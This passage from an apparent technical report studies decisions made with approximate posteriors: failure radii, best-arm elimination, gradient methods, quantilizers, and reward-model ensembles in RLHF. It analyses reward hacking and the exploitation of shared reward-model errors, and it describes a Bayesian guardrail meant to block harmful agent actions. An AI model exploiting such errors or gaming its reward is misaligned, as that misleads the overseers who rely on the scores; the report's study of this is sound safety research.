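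The advantage of drawing from the proposal was larger in high dimensions. The experiment measured temperatures at up to 100 points in the plant, used 200 draws for each decision, and averaged the results over 100 runs. At 100 points, posterior draws never identified the best action, while draws from the proposal sometimes did.

The robot had to choose one of four directions without knowing which end of a room it was in. Reaching the charger earned a reward of 400, falling down the stairs earned 1, and any other outcome earned 10. The proposal concentrated on positions near the charger, and a few draws were enough to find the best direction almost every time.

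In practice, one usually has to draw from the proposal with a Markov chain, as in these tests. The derivation assumes independent draws and ignores how quickly the chain mixes. In the example with 20 risky actions, the bad regions hold most of the proposal's probability, but a chain still has to find them and move between them.

The formula also treats all pairs of actions alike, because the best action is unknown. If a thousand poor actions differ greatly in one region and the two best actions differ only in another, most draws fall in the first region and give no information about which of the two best actions to choose.

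### Distances to an adequate decision and to a bad one

Plummer asks how much an approximation would have to change before the decision changed. Starting from a baseline approximation Q₀, Plummer defines two distances:

- The repair radius is the smallest KL divergence to Q₀ from any ε-adequate distribution, meaning one under which some action with regret of at most ε is optimal. It is zero if Q₀ is already ε-adequate.
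- The failure radius applies when the action chosen under Q₀ has regret below ε. It is the smallest KL divergence to Q₀ from any distribution that leads to an action with regret above ε.

Suppose the task is to estimate θ with squared-error loss. The best estimate is the posterior mean m, and an estimate a has regret (a − m)², so every estimate within √ε of m is acceptable. Let the baseline be normal with mean m₀ and variance v. The cheapest way to move its mean by h is to shift the whole distribution, which costs a KL divergence of h²/(2v). Therefore,

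repair radius = (|m₀ − m| − √ε)²/(2v) if |m₀ − m| > √ε,

failure radius = (√ε − |m₀ − m|)²/(2v) if |m₀ − m| < √ε.

For example, suppose m = 0, m₀ = 0.5 and v = 1. With ε = 0.04, estimates must be within 0.2 of zero. The baseline has to move 0.3 closer to zero, so the repair radius is 0.045. With ε = 1, the baseline is adequate and can move 0.5 further from zero before it fails, so the failure radius is 0.125.

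An unreliable approximation can have a large failure radius. If the baseline variance were 0.02, as in the previous section's mean-field approximation, instead of 1, the failure radius would be 6.25. The decision would be no better, but any given shift of the mean requires a larger radius when the baseline is overconfident.

Under suitable conditions, the chance that n independent draws from Q₀ lead to an unacceptable action also depends on the failure radius, falling roughly like e^(−n × failure radius). If Q₀ is the exact posterior for the computer and ε is below 8, failure requires raising the probability of "good" from 0.4 to above 2/3, so the failure radius is a KL divergence of 0.145. With 100 draws, the chance is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, consistent with the earlier figure of less than one in a million.

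How much an error in a given direction matters depends on how quickly regret grows as the action moves that way, and on how little the baseline has to change to move it. The exact posterior and the loss determine how quickly regret grows. Suppose a decision-maker estimates two quantities, and an error in the first causes 100 times as much regret as an equal error in the second. If the baseline is equally wide for both, a given KL divergence can cause 100 times as much regret through the first. But if the baseline's standard deviation is ten times larger for the second, the same divergence can move that estimate ten times as far, so it can cause equal regret through either quantity.

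For small changes, Plummer ranks directions by the regret each can cause per unit of KL divergence. An approximation can ignore a direction if that regret per unit, multiplied by the largest divergence the decision-maker wants to guard against, is within the tolerance ε. The ranking covers smooth problems with a single best action, so it does not apply to choices that jump from one option to another, such as whether to shut down a reactor. The two radii are still defined for those choices.

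All these quantities depend on regret under the exact posterior, which the decision-maker cannot compute. Plummer treats them as known and leaves the error from estimating them to later work. The framework can therefore guide the design of an approximation, but it does not yet give analysts a way to test one.

### One fit for several decisions

An approximation that suits one decision can be poor for another, and Plummer gives an example. The posterior is normal with four components, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two have correlation 0.70, the last two have correlation 0.35, and the pairs are independent. The two decisions are to estimate the mean square of (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and that of (θ₃ + θ₄)/√2, each with squared-error loss.

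| Approximation | KL divergence from it to the posterior | Regret, first decision | Regret, second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the correlation of 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Keeps only the correlation of 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Keeps neither | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The approximation with more than eight times the KL divergence is better for someone who faces only the second decision. Someone who might face either decision needs both correlations or has to accept some regret.

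These methods all require a specified utility, but *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) makes it easier to change. It corrects the predictions computed from the approximate posterior so that they favor high-utility decisions, without changing the posterior itself. A new utility therefore requires only a new correction, and the correction works with any approximate inference method. Andrews and Shapiro's bound covers every decision in a class at once, but it needs an approximation that is accurate for the whole class.

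Weighted draws are also easier to reuse than a fitted q, because reweighting them for a new utility still converges to the right answer as the number of draws grows. However, the accuracy may be poor. In the example with 20 risky actions, 98 percent of the posterior lies outside the bad regions, but only about 24 of the 1,000 draws fall there, so a later query about ordinary outcomes would have to rely on those 24.

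The literature only partly solves the problem of getting stuck. Jaiswal and colleagues note that practical algorithms for the calibrated objective can guarantee only a local optimum, and they leave this to future work. Running the alternation from several starting actions helps if one of them leads to the best action. The decision-maker then has to compare the final actions using the bounds or fresh posterior draws, because each fitted q may overestimate the value of its own action.

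## Choosing well without accuracy for every action

Fresh posterior draws give an unbiased estimate of any action's value, however that action was found. Such an estimate is much easier to get than accurate estimates for all actions, and several other procedures also avoid the need for uniform accuracy.

### Testing the chosen action on fresh draws

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, 740 fresh draws are enough to estimate U(c), for the chosen action c, to within 0.05 with 95 percent probability. The same number is enough whether the search that found c covered ten actions or a trillion.

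The test mainly helps the decision-maker choose between c and a fallback of known value. It does not reduce the regret of c or show whether a better action exists.

Selection becomes a problem again if the decision-maker keeps testing new candidates until one passes. Suppose every candidate has utilities of 0 or 1 and an expected utility of 0.5, and the decision-maker accepts the first whose average over 740 fresh draws reaches 0.55. A given candidate passes only about 0.3 percent of the time, but among a thousand candidates, at least one passes about 96 percent of the time. The accepted candidate's estimate is then too high by at least 0.05.

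Making the tests gradually stricter solves this problem. If the jth test has a failure probability of δ/[j(j + 1)], all the failure probabilities together add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. By Hoeffding's inequality, the jth test then needs

ln(2j(j + 1)/δ) / (2ε²)

fresh draws. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 880 draws for the first test and 3,500 for the thousandth.

Retesting works less well against rare outcomes. In the earlier example, 20 risky actions each lose 1,000 in a region of probability 0.001, and a safe action is worth 0.5. Suppose the decision-maker takes the risky actions that looked good in a first batch of 1,000 draws, retests each with 1,000 fresh draws, and accepts the first that looks good again. Each risky action has a 0.37² ≈ 0.135 chance of looking good twice, so the decision-maker still chooses a risky action about 95 percent of the time.

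### Spending evaluations on close contenders

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding the best of several options from noisy evaluations, using as few evaluations as possible. Here, one evaluation means computing u(a, θ) for one action at one posterior draw. A standard approach is successive elimination, which can proceed in stages:

1. Estimate every remaining action to within ε, starting with a large ε.
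2. Drop the actions whose estimates are more than 2ε below the highest.
3. Halve ε and repeat, until one action remains or 2ε is an acceptable regret.

If the estimates are this accurate, the procedure keeps the best action b and drops every action a whose gap, U(b) − U(a), exceeds 4ε.

In one example, 1,000 actions have utilities of 0 or 1. Ten have expected utilities between 0.75 and 0.8, with the best at 0.8, and the other 990 have expected utilities of 0.3. Three stages, with ε = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, keep the regret within 0.05. For 95 percent confidence, the union bound over all actions and stages requires cumulative totals of about 585, 2,340 and 9,360 draws. The first stage eliminates the 990 poor actions after 585 evaluations each, so the total is about 670,000 evaluations. Estimating the expected utilities of all 1,000 actions to within 0.025 would take about 8.5 million.

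Elimination does not reduce the number of draws in this example, because all actions can share the same draws and the last stage needs 9,360, slightly more than the 8,480 needed to estimate every action to within 0.025. The method is therefore useful when evaluating a utility requires a long simulation, but not when sampling from the posterior takes most of the computation.

More generally, the number of evaluations needed to find a unique best action grows like the sum of 1/gap² over the other actions, multiplied by logarithmic factors. As *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) explains, actions with large gaps need few evaluations because they are easy to tell from the best. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) shows that the sum gives the right order up to a factor of log K, where K is the number of actions. It also gives a method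 for a fixed budget of evaluations, which rejects actions one at a time and needs no tuning.

The exact minimum is more complicated than this sum. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, derive it for very small failure probabilities. Their method divides the evaluations so that all possible wrong decisions become equally likely. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) gives a single algorithm that comes close to the minimum for each particular set of gaps, given only the actions and the confidence level. The algorithm takes fresh observations for each estimate at each stage, so earlier choices do not bias later ones.

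Using the same draws to evaluate every action can reduce the number of evaluations further, because errors common to two actions cancel when they are compared. *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (2023) bases elimination on the variance of the difference between two utilities instead of their separate variances. If the utilities have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, telling the actions apart can take about a hundredth as many evaluations as with independent draws.

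If the utilities have no common structure, every action needs some evaluations. A search that ignores half the actions misses the best one half the time when it is equally likely to be anywhere. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) finds that, for a large number of actions K with utilities between 0 and 1, elimination needs about

K ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

evaluations in the worst case to keep the regret within ε. For a million actions and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 600 million. It is much less than the 6.7 billion that the union bound gave for separate draws, but it still grows in proportion to K.

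### Small steps on fresh draws

When actions vary continuously and utility is concave in the action, a decision-maker can avoid listing the actions and using a union bound. Concave means that the utility of an average of two actions is at least the average of their utilities. Researchers who study minimization call such problems convex because the loss is convex.

Suppose the allowed actions form a convex set, no action is farther than R from the starting point, and the slope of the utility never exceeds L. At each step t, stochastic gradient ascent takes a new draw θₜ, computes the slope gₜ of u(a, θₜ) at the current action aₜ, and moves to aₜ + ηgₜ, where η is a small step size. If this point is not allowed, the method moves to the nearest allowed action instead. After n steps, it outputs the average of the actions it visited.

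The proof follows the squared distance to the best action b:

|aₜ₊₁ − b|² ≤ |aₜ − b|² − 2ηgₜ·(b − aₜ) + η²L².

By concavity, u(b, θₜ) − u(aₜ, θₜ) is at most gₜ·(b − aₜ). Adding up the inequalities for all n steps and setting η = R/(L√n) shows that this difference in utility, averaged over the steps, is at most RL/√n. The current action aₜ depends only on earlier draws, so u(aₜ, θₜ) has expectation U(aₜ) given those draws. Concavity also makes the output at least as good as the average of the visited actions, so

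expected regret ≤ RL/√n.

In any dimension, 400 draws keep the expected regret within 0.05 when R = L = 1. For actions in a ball with 1,000 parameters, the earlier union bound over a net required 1.7 million draws to estimate every action to within 0.05. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar bound that holds with high probability, with an extra factor of √ln(1/δ).

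Their paper also shows that maximizing the average over one fixed set of draws can fail on the same kind of problem. In their example, θ switches each coordinate on or off with equal probability. The loss from an action a is the length of a, counting only the coordinates that are on. The best action is zero, which has no loss. With ten draws and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one coordinate is off in every draw. Moving a distance of 1 along that coordinate then has an estimated loss of zero but a true expected loss of 1/2.

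Staying at zero also has an estimated loss of zero, so a maximizer could still choose it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by adding a small term to the loss that makes the empirical optimum unique. With infinitely many coordinates, the regret is then at least 0.49 for any number of draws.

The first example needs a number of coordinates that grows exponentially with the number of draws. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) shows that six parameters per draw are enough. The construction has 2^(d/6) well-separated directions in d dimensions, and each draw marks a random half of them. The loss is 1/2 unless the action moves far enough along a marked direction, and moving a distance of 1 along such a direction raises it to 1. With at most d/6 draws, at least one direction remains unmarked with probability above one half. Moving a distance of 1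 along that direction looks optimal, because the average loss over the draws is 1/2, but the true expected loss is 3/4. For 1,000 parameters, this can happen with 166 draws, while the bound for stochastic gradient ascent with the same number of draws is 0.08.

Feldman left open whether every maximizer can fail when the dimension grows only in proportion to the number of draws. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that this can happen. For any n, they construct a problem with 6n parameters in which, at least half the time, every action whose average over the n draws is within order n^(−3/2) of the maximum has regret above a fixed constant. Small errors in the optimization therefore do not prevent the failure.

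*Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) collects the known rates for concave utilities with slope at most 1 on a ball of radius R. The last column gives their values, without constants, for R = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Goal | Growth in the number of draws | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Regret within ε, stochastic gradient method | R² ln(1/δ)/ε² | 1,200 |
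| Regret within ε, any maximizer for a fixed set of draws | Rd/ε + R² ln(1/δ)/ε² | 21,000 |
| Error within ε for every action | R² [d + ln(1/δ)]/ε² | 400,000 |

The last row measures each action's error relative to a reference action, so it ignores errors that all actions share.

These results show that a good choice does not require uniform accuracy. With 100 draws and 2¹⁰⁰ coordinates in the on-or-off example, at least one estimate is wrong by 1/2 in most runs, yet the gradient method's expected regret is at most 0.1. The method uses each draw to improve the current action, rather than searching for the action that best fits all the draws.

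Maximizing over fixed draws can also work if the decision-maker subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the action. In the on-or-off example, the penalty breaks the tie in favor of staying at zero. Burla and Livni note that a penalty coefficient of order 1/√n gives an expected regret of order 1/√n in every problem of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a related result for utilities that already curve downwards everywhere. For these utilities, the action that maximizes the average approaches the best action even if the estimates do not converge uniformly.

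That result does not contradict Vapnik's theorem, which shows that uniform convergence is necessary for this procedure to have a stricter property. Under that property, the procedure must also succeed after someone removes the best actions from the set.

The advantage of gradient methods depends on concavity. Cheng and colleagues prove that without it, all three goals in the table need a number of draws of order R²[d + ln(1/δ)]/ε². Steep utilities also require many draws, because the number grows with L². If a utility falls by 1,000 over a distance of 0.1, L is at least 10,000, and keeping the bound at 0.05 with R = 1 takes 40 billion draws.

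### Ranking actions by a lower bound

Some actions may have much more accurate estimates than others. Suppose the decision-maker has a width w(a) for each action such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ w(a) for all actions at once. Let c now be the action with the highest lower bound, Û(a) − w(a). Then

U(c) ≥ Û(c) − w(c) ≥ Û(b) − w(b) ≥ U(b) − 2w(b),

so the regret is at most 2w(b). Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the same bound for sequences of decisions based on a fixed dataset, with the widths added up along the path that the best policy would take. If the decision-maker instead chose the highest estimate, the limit would be w(b) + w(c), which could be large because the search favors actions with inaccurate estimates.

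In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose each of the ten contenders has 8,480 draws, while each poor action has only five draws of its own. A poor action has utility 1 at all five draws with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. If the draws are independent, this happens to at least one of the 990 poor actions in 91 percent of runs. Its estimated utility of 1 is then higher than the contenders' estimates, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.5.

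Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give widths of 0.025 for the contenders and 1.03 for the poor actions. A poor action with five successes has a lower bound of −0.03, so a decision-maker who ranks actions by their lower bounds chooses a contender. The guarantee requires valid widths for the poor actions, but not accurate estimates.

This method still needs a uniform guarantee, though the widths can differ between actions. If some widths are too small, choosing the action with the highest lower bound will tend to favor those actions. In the example with 20 risky actions, the standard error computed from the draws is zero whenever they miss an action's bad region, so a width based on it would also be zero and the lower bound would equal the estimate of 1. A width based on the full range of 1,001 is about 58 for 1,000 draws. With that width, the decision-maker takes the safe action,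 whose value is known exactly, but would also reject a risky action truly worth 10.

Subtracting equal widths from the estimates does not change their ranking. Hoeffding's inequality gives equal widths when all actions have the same range and the same number of draws. Lower bounds then help only in comparisons with an action whose value is known more accurately.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

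A decision-maker can limit how strongly the choice favors high estimates, instead of trying to find the best action. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this purpose. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as one reflecting what people usually do. It ranks the actions by estimated expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution.

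No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution. For any harm h(a) that is zero or positive,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference distribution.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the case q = 0.1, where the factor is 10. This bound is the earlier change-of-measure bound with a density ratio of at most 1/q. It also holds for overestimates, whether they come from unlucky draws, a poor variational approximation or a chain that never reached part of the posterior.

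In the earlier example with a million equally likely actions, a hundred worthless ones have an estimate of 1. If the other estimates are exact, the average overestimate is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses among the 10,000 actions with the highest estimates, so it picks a worthless one 1% of the time. Its expected overestimate is 0.01, which equals the bound.

In return, the decision-maker usually does not choose the best action. If the expected utilities of a million actions follow a normal distribution, the top one percent are on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best is about 4.9 above it. A smaller q narrows this difference but weakens the protection.

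*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this trade-off is worthwhile. If the true value never exceeds the estimate, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee available from a limit on the average error. If estimates can also be too low, the average must count only overestimates, because underestimates can cancel them out. Suppose 99 percent of actions are underestimated by 0.01 and the top one percent are overestimated by 0.99. The net average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses an action whose value is overestimated by 0.99.

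Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the learner differed from the true one. On all three, quantilizers had better true scores than a learner that maximized the given score. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on a task with a hopping robot, clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations alone. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

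Best-of-N sampling, which developers use to select among a language model's responses, has a similar guarantee. It draws N actions from the reference distribution and chooses the one with the highest estimate, so no action becomes more than N times as likely. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the selected response's estimate is at least as high as a random response's with probability N/(N + 1), but the regret can grow like √N times the root-mean-square error of the estimates. The paper proposes a more random selection rule. When the errors are normally distributed, the expected overestimate under this rule approaches a finite limit as N grows, while under ordinary best-of-N it grows without limit.

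The right strength of selection is hard to know. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection becomes stronger, true utility can rise and then fall past a threshold that depends on the unknown errors. *MONA* (2025) similarly criticizes quantilizers because q and the reference distribution are both hard to set. The reference distribution must also be quite safe, because with q = 0.01, a disastrous action that has a one percent chance under it could become certain to be chosen.

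Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further when the harm comes from the whole sequence. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference distribution. If each choice causes its own separate harm, the factor for each one remains 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions under an assumption of this kind and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

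### Five procedures on the same thousand actions

We can compare all five procedures on the example with ten contenders and 990 poor actions. Gradient methods need continuous actions, so the decision-maker chooses a lottery over the 1,000 actions and adjusts its probabilities after each draw. A standard version multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the action's utility at that draw, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Its expected regret is at most √(ln K/(2n)).

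| Procedure | Utility evaluations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws for one chosen action | 740 | Its value to within 0.05, no limit on regret |
| Successive elimination | 670,000 | Regret within 0.05 |
| Gradient method over lotteries | 1.4 million | Expected regret within 0.05 |
| Highest lower bound, five draws for each poor action | 90,000 | Regret within 0.05 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Depends on the ranking method | At most 100 times the average harm |

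Of the first four guarantees, the one for the gradient method is an average over runs, and the others hold with 95 percent probability. The gradient method has no advantage over ordinary maximization here, because choosing the action with the highest average over the same 1,380 draws gives the same bound on expected regret. This follows from the earlier argument that expected regret is at most the expected overestimate. The low count for lower bounds depends on most of the draws having already gone to the contenders.

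If the ranking separates the contenders from the poor actions, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks a contender. With q = 0.02, it picks a poor action half the time, so its expected regret is between 0.25 and 0.275.

Suppose a Markov chain has missed a large part of the posterior, and ten of the poor actions therefore have an estimate of 1. More draws from the same chain repeat the error, so fresh-draw tests, elimination and the gradient method all favor these ten actions. Lower bounds also fail if their widths don't account for the missing part. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also always picks one of the ten. With q = 0.02, it picks a contender half the time, and its expected regret is the same as before the error.

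## AI agents that are uncertain about their goals

Some researchers propose that an AI agent should hold a probability distribution over what people value, instead of maximizing one fixed utility function. In this report's notation, θ describes people's values as well as the state of the world, an action a is a plan, and u(a, θ) is how good the plan would be if θ were true. The agent updates on evidence such as human choices and instructions, then picks the plan with the highest expected utility U(a) under its posterior.

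Making an AI agent uncertain about its goals is meant to avoid the harm that comes from optimizing a proxy, a measure that resembles the real goal but differs from it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes countering this with an AI that stays uncertain about human intentions and therefore acts conservatively. According to the paper, this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning.

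### Whether a mixture of goals is safer than one goal

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) doubts that uncertainty solves the problem. He argues that a weighted mixture of imperfect utility functions is itself an imperfect utility function, and asks why optimizing it should be safe when optimizing its parts is not. The weights only set the rate at which the agent trades one candidate goal against another. Suppose every candidate utility function ranges from 0 to 1 and the correct one has a weight of 0.4. A plan worth 0 under the correct function and 1 under all the others has an expected utility of 0.6. The agent prefers it to a plan worth 1 under the correct function and 0 under the others, which has an expected utility of 0.4. The correct function is guaranteed some influence only if its weight is above one half.

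A commenter replies that this worst case assumes utility roughly linear in resources, and that even a small weight can protect something important if people's values imply steep losses when it runs out. A model from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* can be used to check this. An agent chooses nonnegative amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and people value x + y. An agent that maximizes x alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, worth 4.25, even if it started from x = y = 3, worth 6.

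If the agent gives the correct utility a probability of 10 percent and the proxy x a probability of 90 percent, it maximizes x + 0.1y. This leads to x = 4.18 and y = 0.86, which is worth 5.05 to people, compared with a best possible value of 6.64. Uncertainty helps here, but only if the agent gives the correct utility a high enough probability. Below 1/19, or about 5 percent, the agent again produces no beauty at all.

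Demski also notes that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Without that assumption, an agent may keep overestimating its plans even after seeing plenty of evidence that it does so. The agents in both examples compute their expected utilities exactly, so the problem is modeling error in their beliefs.

*AISC team report*, by an AI Safety Camp team (2023), takes computational error into account. The team calls a belief distribution ideal if it captures everything the agent knows about its goals. Maximizing expected utility under that distribution would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows, because the expectation already accounts for any predictable overestimate. But the team considers this calculation intractable, because the prior is hard to specify and updating it is computationally hard. The agent therefore maximizes an estimate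 of the ideal expectation, and that estimate is also a proxy.

One of the team's examples shows how much can depend on the estimate. The true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution. The agent sees each value with normal noise added, and the noise's standard deviation varies between plans according to an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. Direct calculation shows that a plan that appears to be worth 3 is worth about 2.3 on average, while one that appears to be worth 10 is worth only about 1.1, because such a high reading almost always comes from a very noisy plan. If the agent instead uses one normal distribution, with the correct overall variance, for the noise in every plan, it values the two plans at 2.5 and 8.5. It then chooses the second and overestimates its value by more than 7 on average.

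A further layer of beliefs about this estimate's errors would also be approximate. The team doubts that more layers help, since the agent has already done its best with what it knows. The team still hopes that Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller gap than optimizing the original proxy.

### The argument from approximation

The case against relying on approximate expected utility has four premises:

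1. An agent with a correct prior and exact expectations does not, on average, overestimate the plan it chooses.
2. Real agents approximate those expectations.
3. They search through many plans.
4. Such a search favors plans whose value the agent overestimates.

The conclusion is that a real agent's chosen plan tends to be worth less than the agent expects, but a shortfall of 0.01 would hardly matter. A case that the proposal fails in practice must also show that the errors are large enough to make the agent choose a much worse plan.

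The claim about exact expectations follows from the laws of probability, and Senn's simulated drug screen illustrated it. Nobody can verify that a prior over human values is correct, but this does not help the proposal's defenders, because a wrong prior would add modeling error to any error the approximation causes.

How much an agent needs to approximate depends on the form of the utility. Suppose people's values are a weighted sum of known features, only the weights are uncertain, and the agent knows each plan's features. The agent can then compute the expected utility of every plan, however many there are, from just the posterior mean of each weight. In the earlier example with utilities of this kind, 2,000 draws kept the largest error below 0.05 in any dimension. But most plans have uncertain consequences, and people's values may not be a simple weighted sum.

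If utilities are bounded and the plans are fixed in advance, the required number of draws grows only logarithmically with the number of plans. An agent that builds each new plan from its earlier estimates can overfit much faster, as in the majority-vote example, but it could detect this by re-checking the chosen plan on fresh draws.

Search favors overestimated plans when the estimates are unbiased and their errors differ from plan to plan. The agent can model its own errors and shrink unreliable estimates before choosing, but if its error model is poor, most of the overestimate can remain, as in the example with noisy plans.

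These defenses work best for an agent that can take new independent draws from its actual posterior. They do much less against the fixed error of a fitted distribution, because more draws from that distribution do not reveal the error. This matters because several proposals for large AI systems rely on amortized inference, which trains a neural network to output posterior probabilities directly. The network's error on a given question is also fixed once training ends.

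Rare catastrophes are a problem even when the draws come from the exact posterior. Much of the caution in the proposal comes from unlikely hypotheses. The agent is supposed to avoid destroying something because there is, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would find its loss terrible. A set of 1,000 draws often misses such a hypothesis, just as it often misses the bad region of one of the 20 risky actions in the earlier example, and fresh draws can miss it again. The agent would have to look for hypotheses under which its chosen plan would be terrible, for example by sampling them more often than their posterior probability implies.

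### Optimizing against several reward models

Experiments on language models provide some indirect evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of what guarantee remains after this optimization, even if the reward model fits the preference data well. Some developers use an ensemble, a group of reward models whose differences serve as a rough measure of uncertainty.

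Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) both found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) report in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' study worked better when their members already differed before reward training. However, all members shared some errors, and optimization could still exploit these.

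Afrin and Shihab's theory explains why such errors matter. Suppose each of J reward models has errors with variance σ² across responses to a prompt, and the errors of any two models on the same response have correlation r. The average score then has error variance

σ² × [1/J + r(J − 1)/J].

With r = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.6σ², about as much as averaging 1.7 independent models would. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce it only as much as averaging two independent ones. Correlation between models has the opposite effect from correlation between actions, because an error that makes all models overrate the same response favors that response, while an error that raises the scores of all responses equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

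As in the earlier bound for normal errors, the expected overestimate at the chosen response is at most √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of the average score's error, where K is the number of responses searched. For 32 responses, the bound is 2.63σ for a single model, 2.04σ for five models with r = 0.5, and 1.18σ for five independent models. In simulations with normal errors, the average overestimate never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. The average regret stayed below 12 percent of its bound, which is twice as large.

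In an experiment with real models, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models and 320 grade-school math problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and only about 3 percent were correct. The reward models then picked one answer per problem. The final test used 120 of the problems.

| Way of choosing among 32 answers | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
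| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Average of five models | 10.0% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Perfect selection | 36.7% |

The five-model average chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced the overestimate, but it still missed most of the available correct answers, and none of the more elaborate rules was reliably better at finding them. The test covers one task and one weak language model, so it is weak evidence about frontier systems. A separate pilot, which trained a language model on preference data with three random seeds, was too small to show whether there was a benefit.

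The rules for combining scores are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula for the effective reward,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β goes to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. Keeping only the first two terms for large β gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −9, the mean is −1, the lowest score is −9, and the formula gives −1.95 for β = 10. An agent that uses anything but the mean is no longer maximizing expected utility. It has become more cautious, which may compensate for a poor approximation but does not make it more accurate.

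Disagreement can reveal only the errors that differ between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward wherever the models or the human raters disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can detect an error shared by all the models from their scores alone. Adding a function of the response to the true quality and subtracting the same function from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

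An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but it has errors too. Afrin and Shihab tried two held-out reward models as a standard. The models' rank correlation was 0.42 on the math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Random errors in the standard are also indistinguishable from errors shared by the whole ensemble. In another of their experiments, four models had an effective number of only about 1.5, but errors in the standard may have caused part of that shortfall. On the math problems, which have exact answers, 80 certification problems gave an estimated error variance of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs of answers.

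### How far an ensemble resembles a posterior

Like a posterior draw, each member of an ensemble is one hypothesis about what people prefer, and the average score estimates expected utility. A Bayesian method would draw each hypothesis with its posterior probability, but ensemble members differ because of their training data, starting networks and random seeds. Nothing ensures that these differences match the remaining uncertainty about human values.

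Ensembles are also small, partly because each additional model adds computation to training or use, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. Even if five members were exact independent draws from the posterior, a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.1 would be missing from the ensemble 59 percent of the time. In the example with happiness and beauty, the agent would then produce no beauty. Its regret would be only 0.02 under its own posterior, in which beauty probably has no value. If people do value beauty, they lose 0.8 compared with the exact calculation.

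Neth adds that a set of proxies can still leave some features unmeasured. A true posterior has the same limitation if all its hypotheses omit a feature, but an ensemble can also miss features that the posterior would include. The experiments therefore test something cruder than the proposal, a small fixed set of models with shared errors. Averaging reduced the exploitation of errors without eliminating it, but the experiments don't show how well an agent with many good posterior draws would do.

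### Bounding the probability of harm

A different proposal uses Bayesian estimates to block dangerous actions instead of choosing the best one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider an agent with a countable list of theories about the world, one of which is true. A guardrail should reject an action if its probability of harm under the true theory might be too high. Their main bound works in three steps:

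1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. For each proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives.

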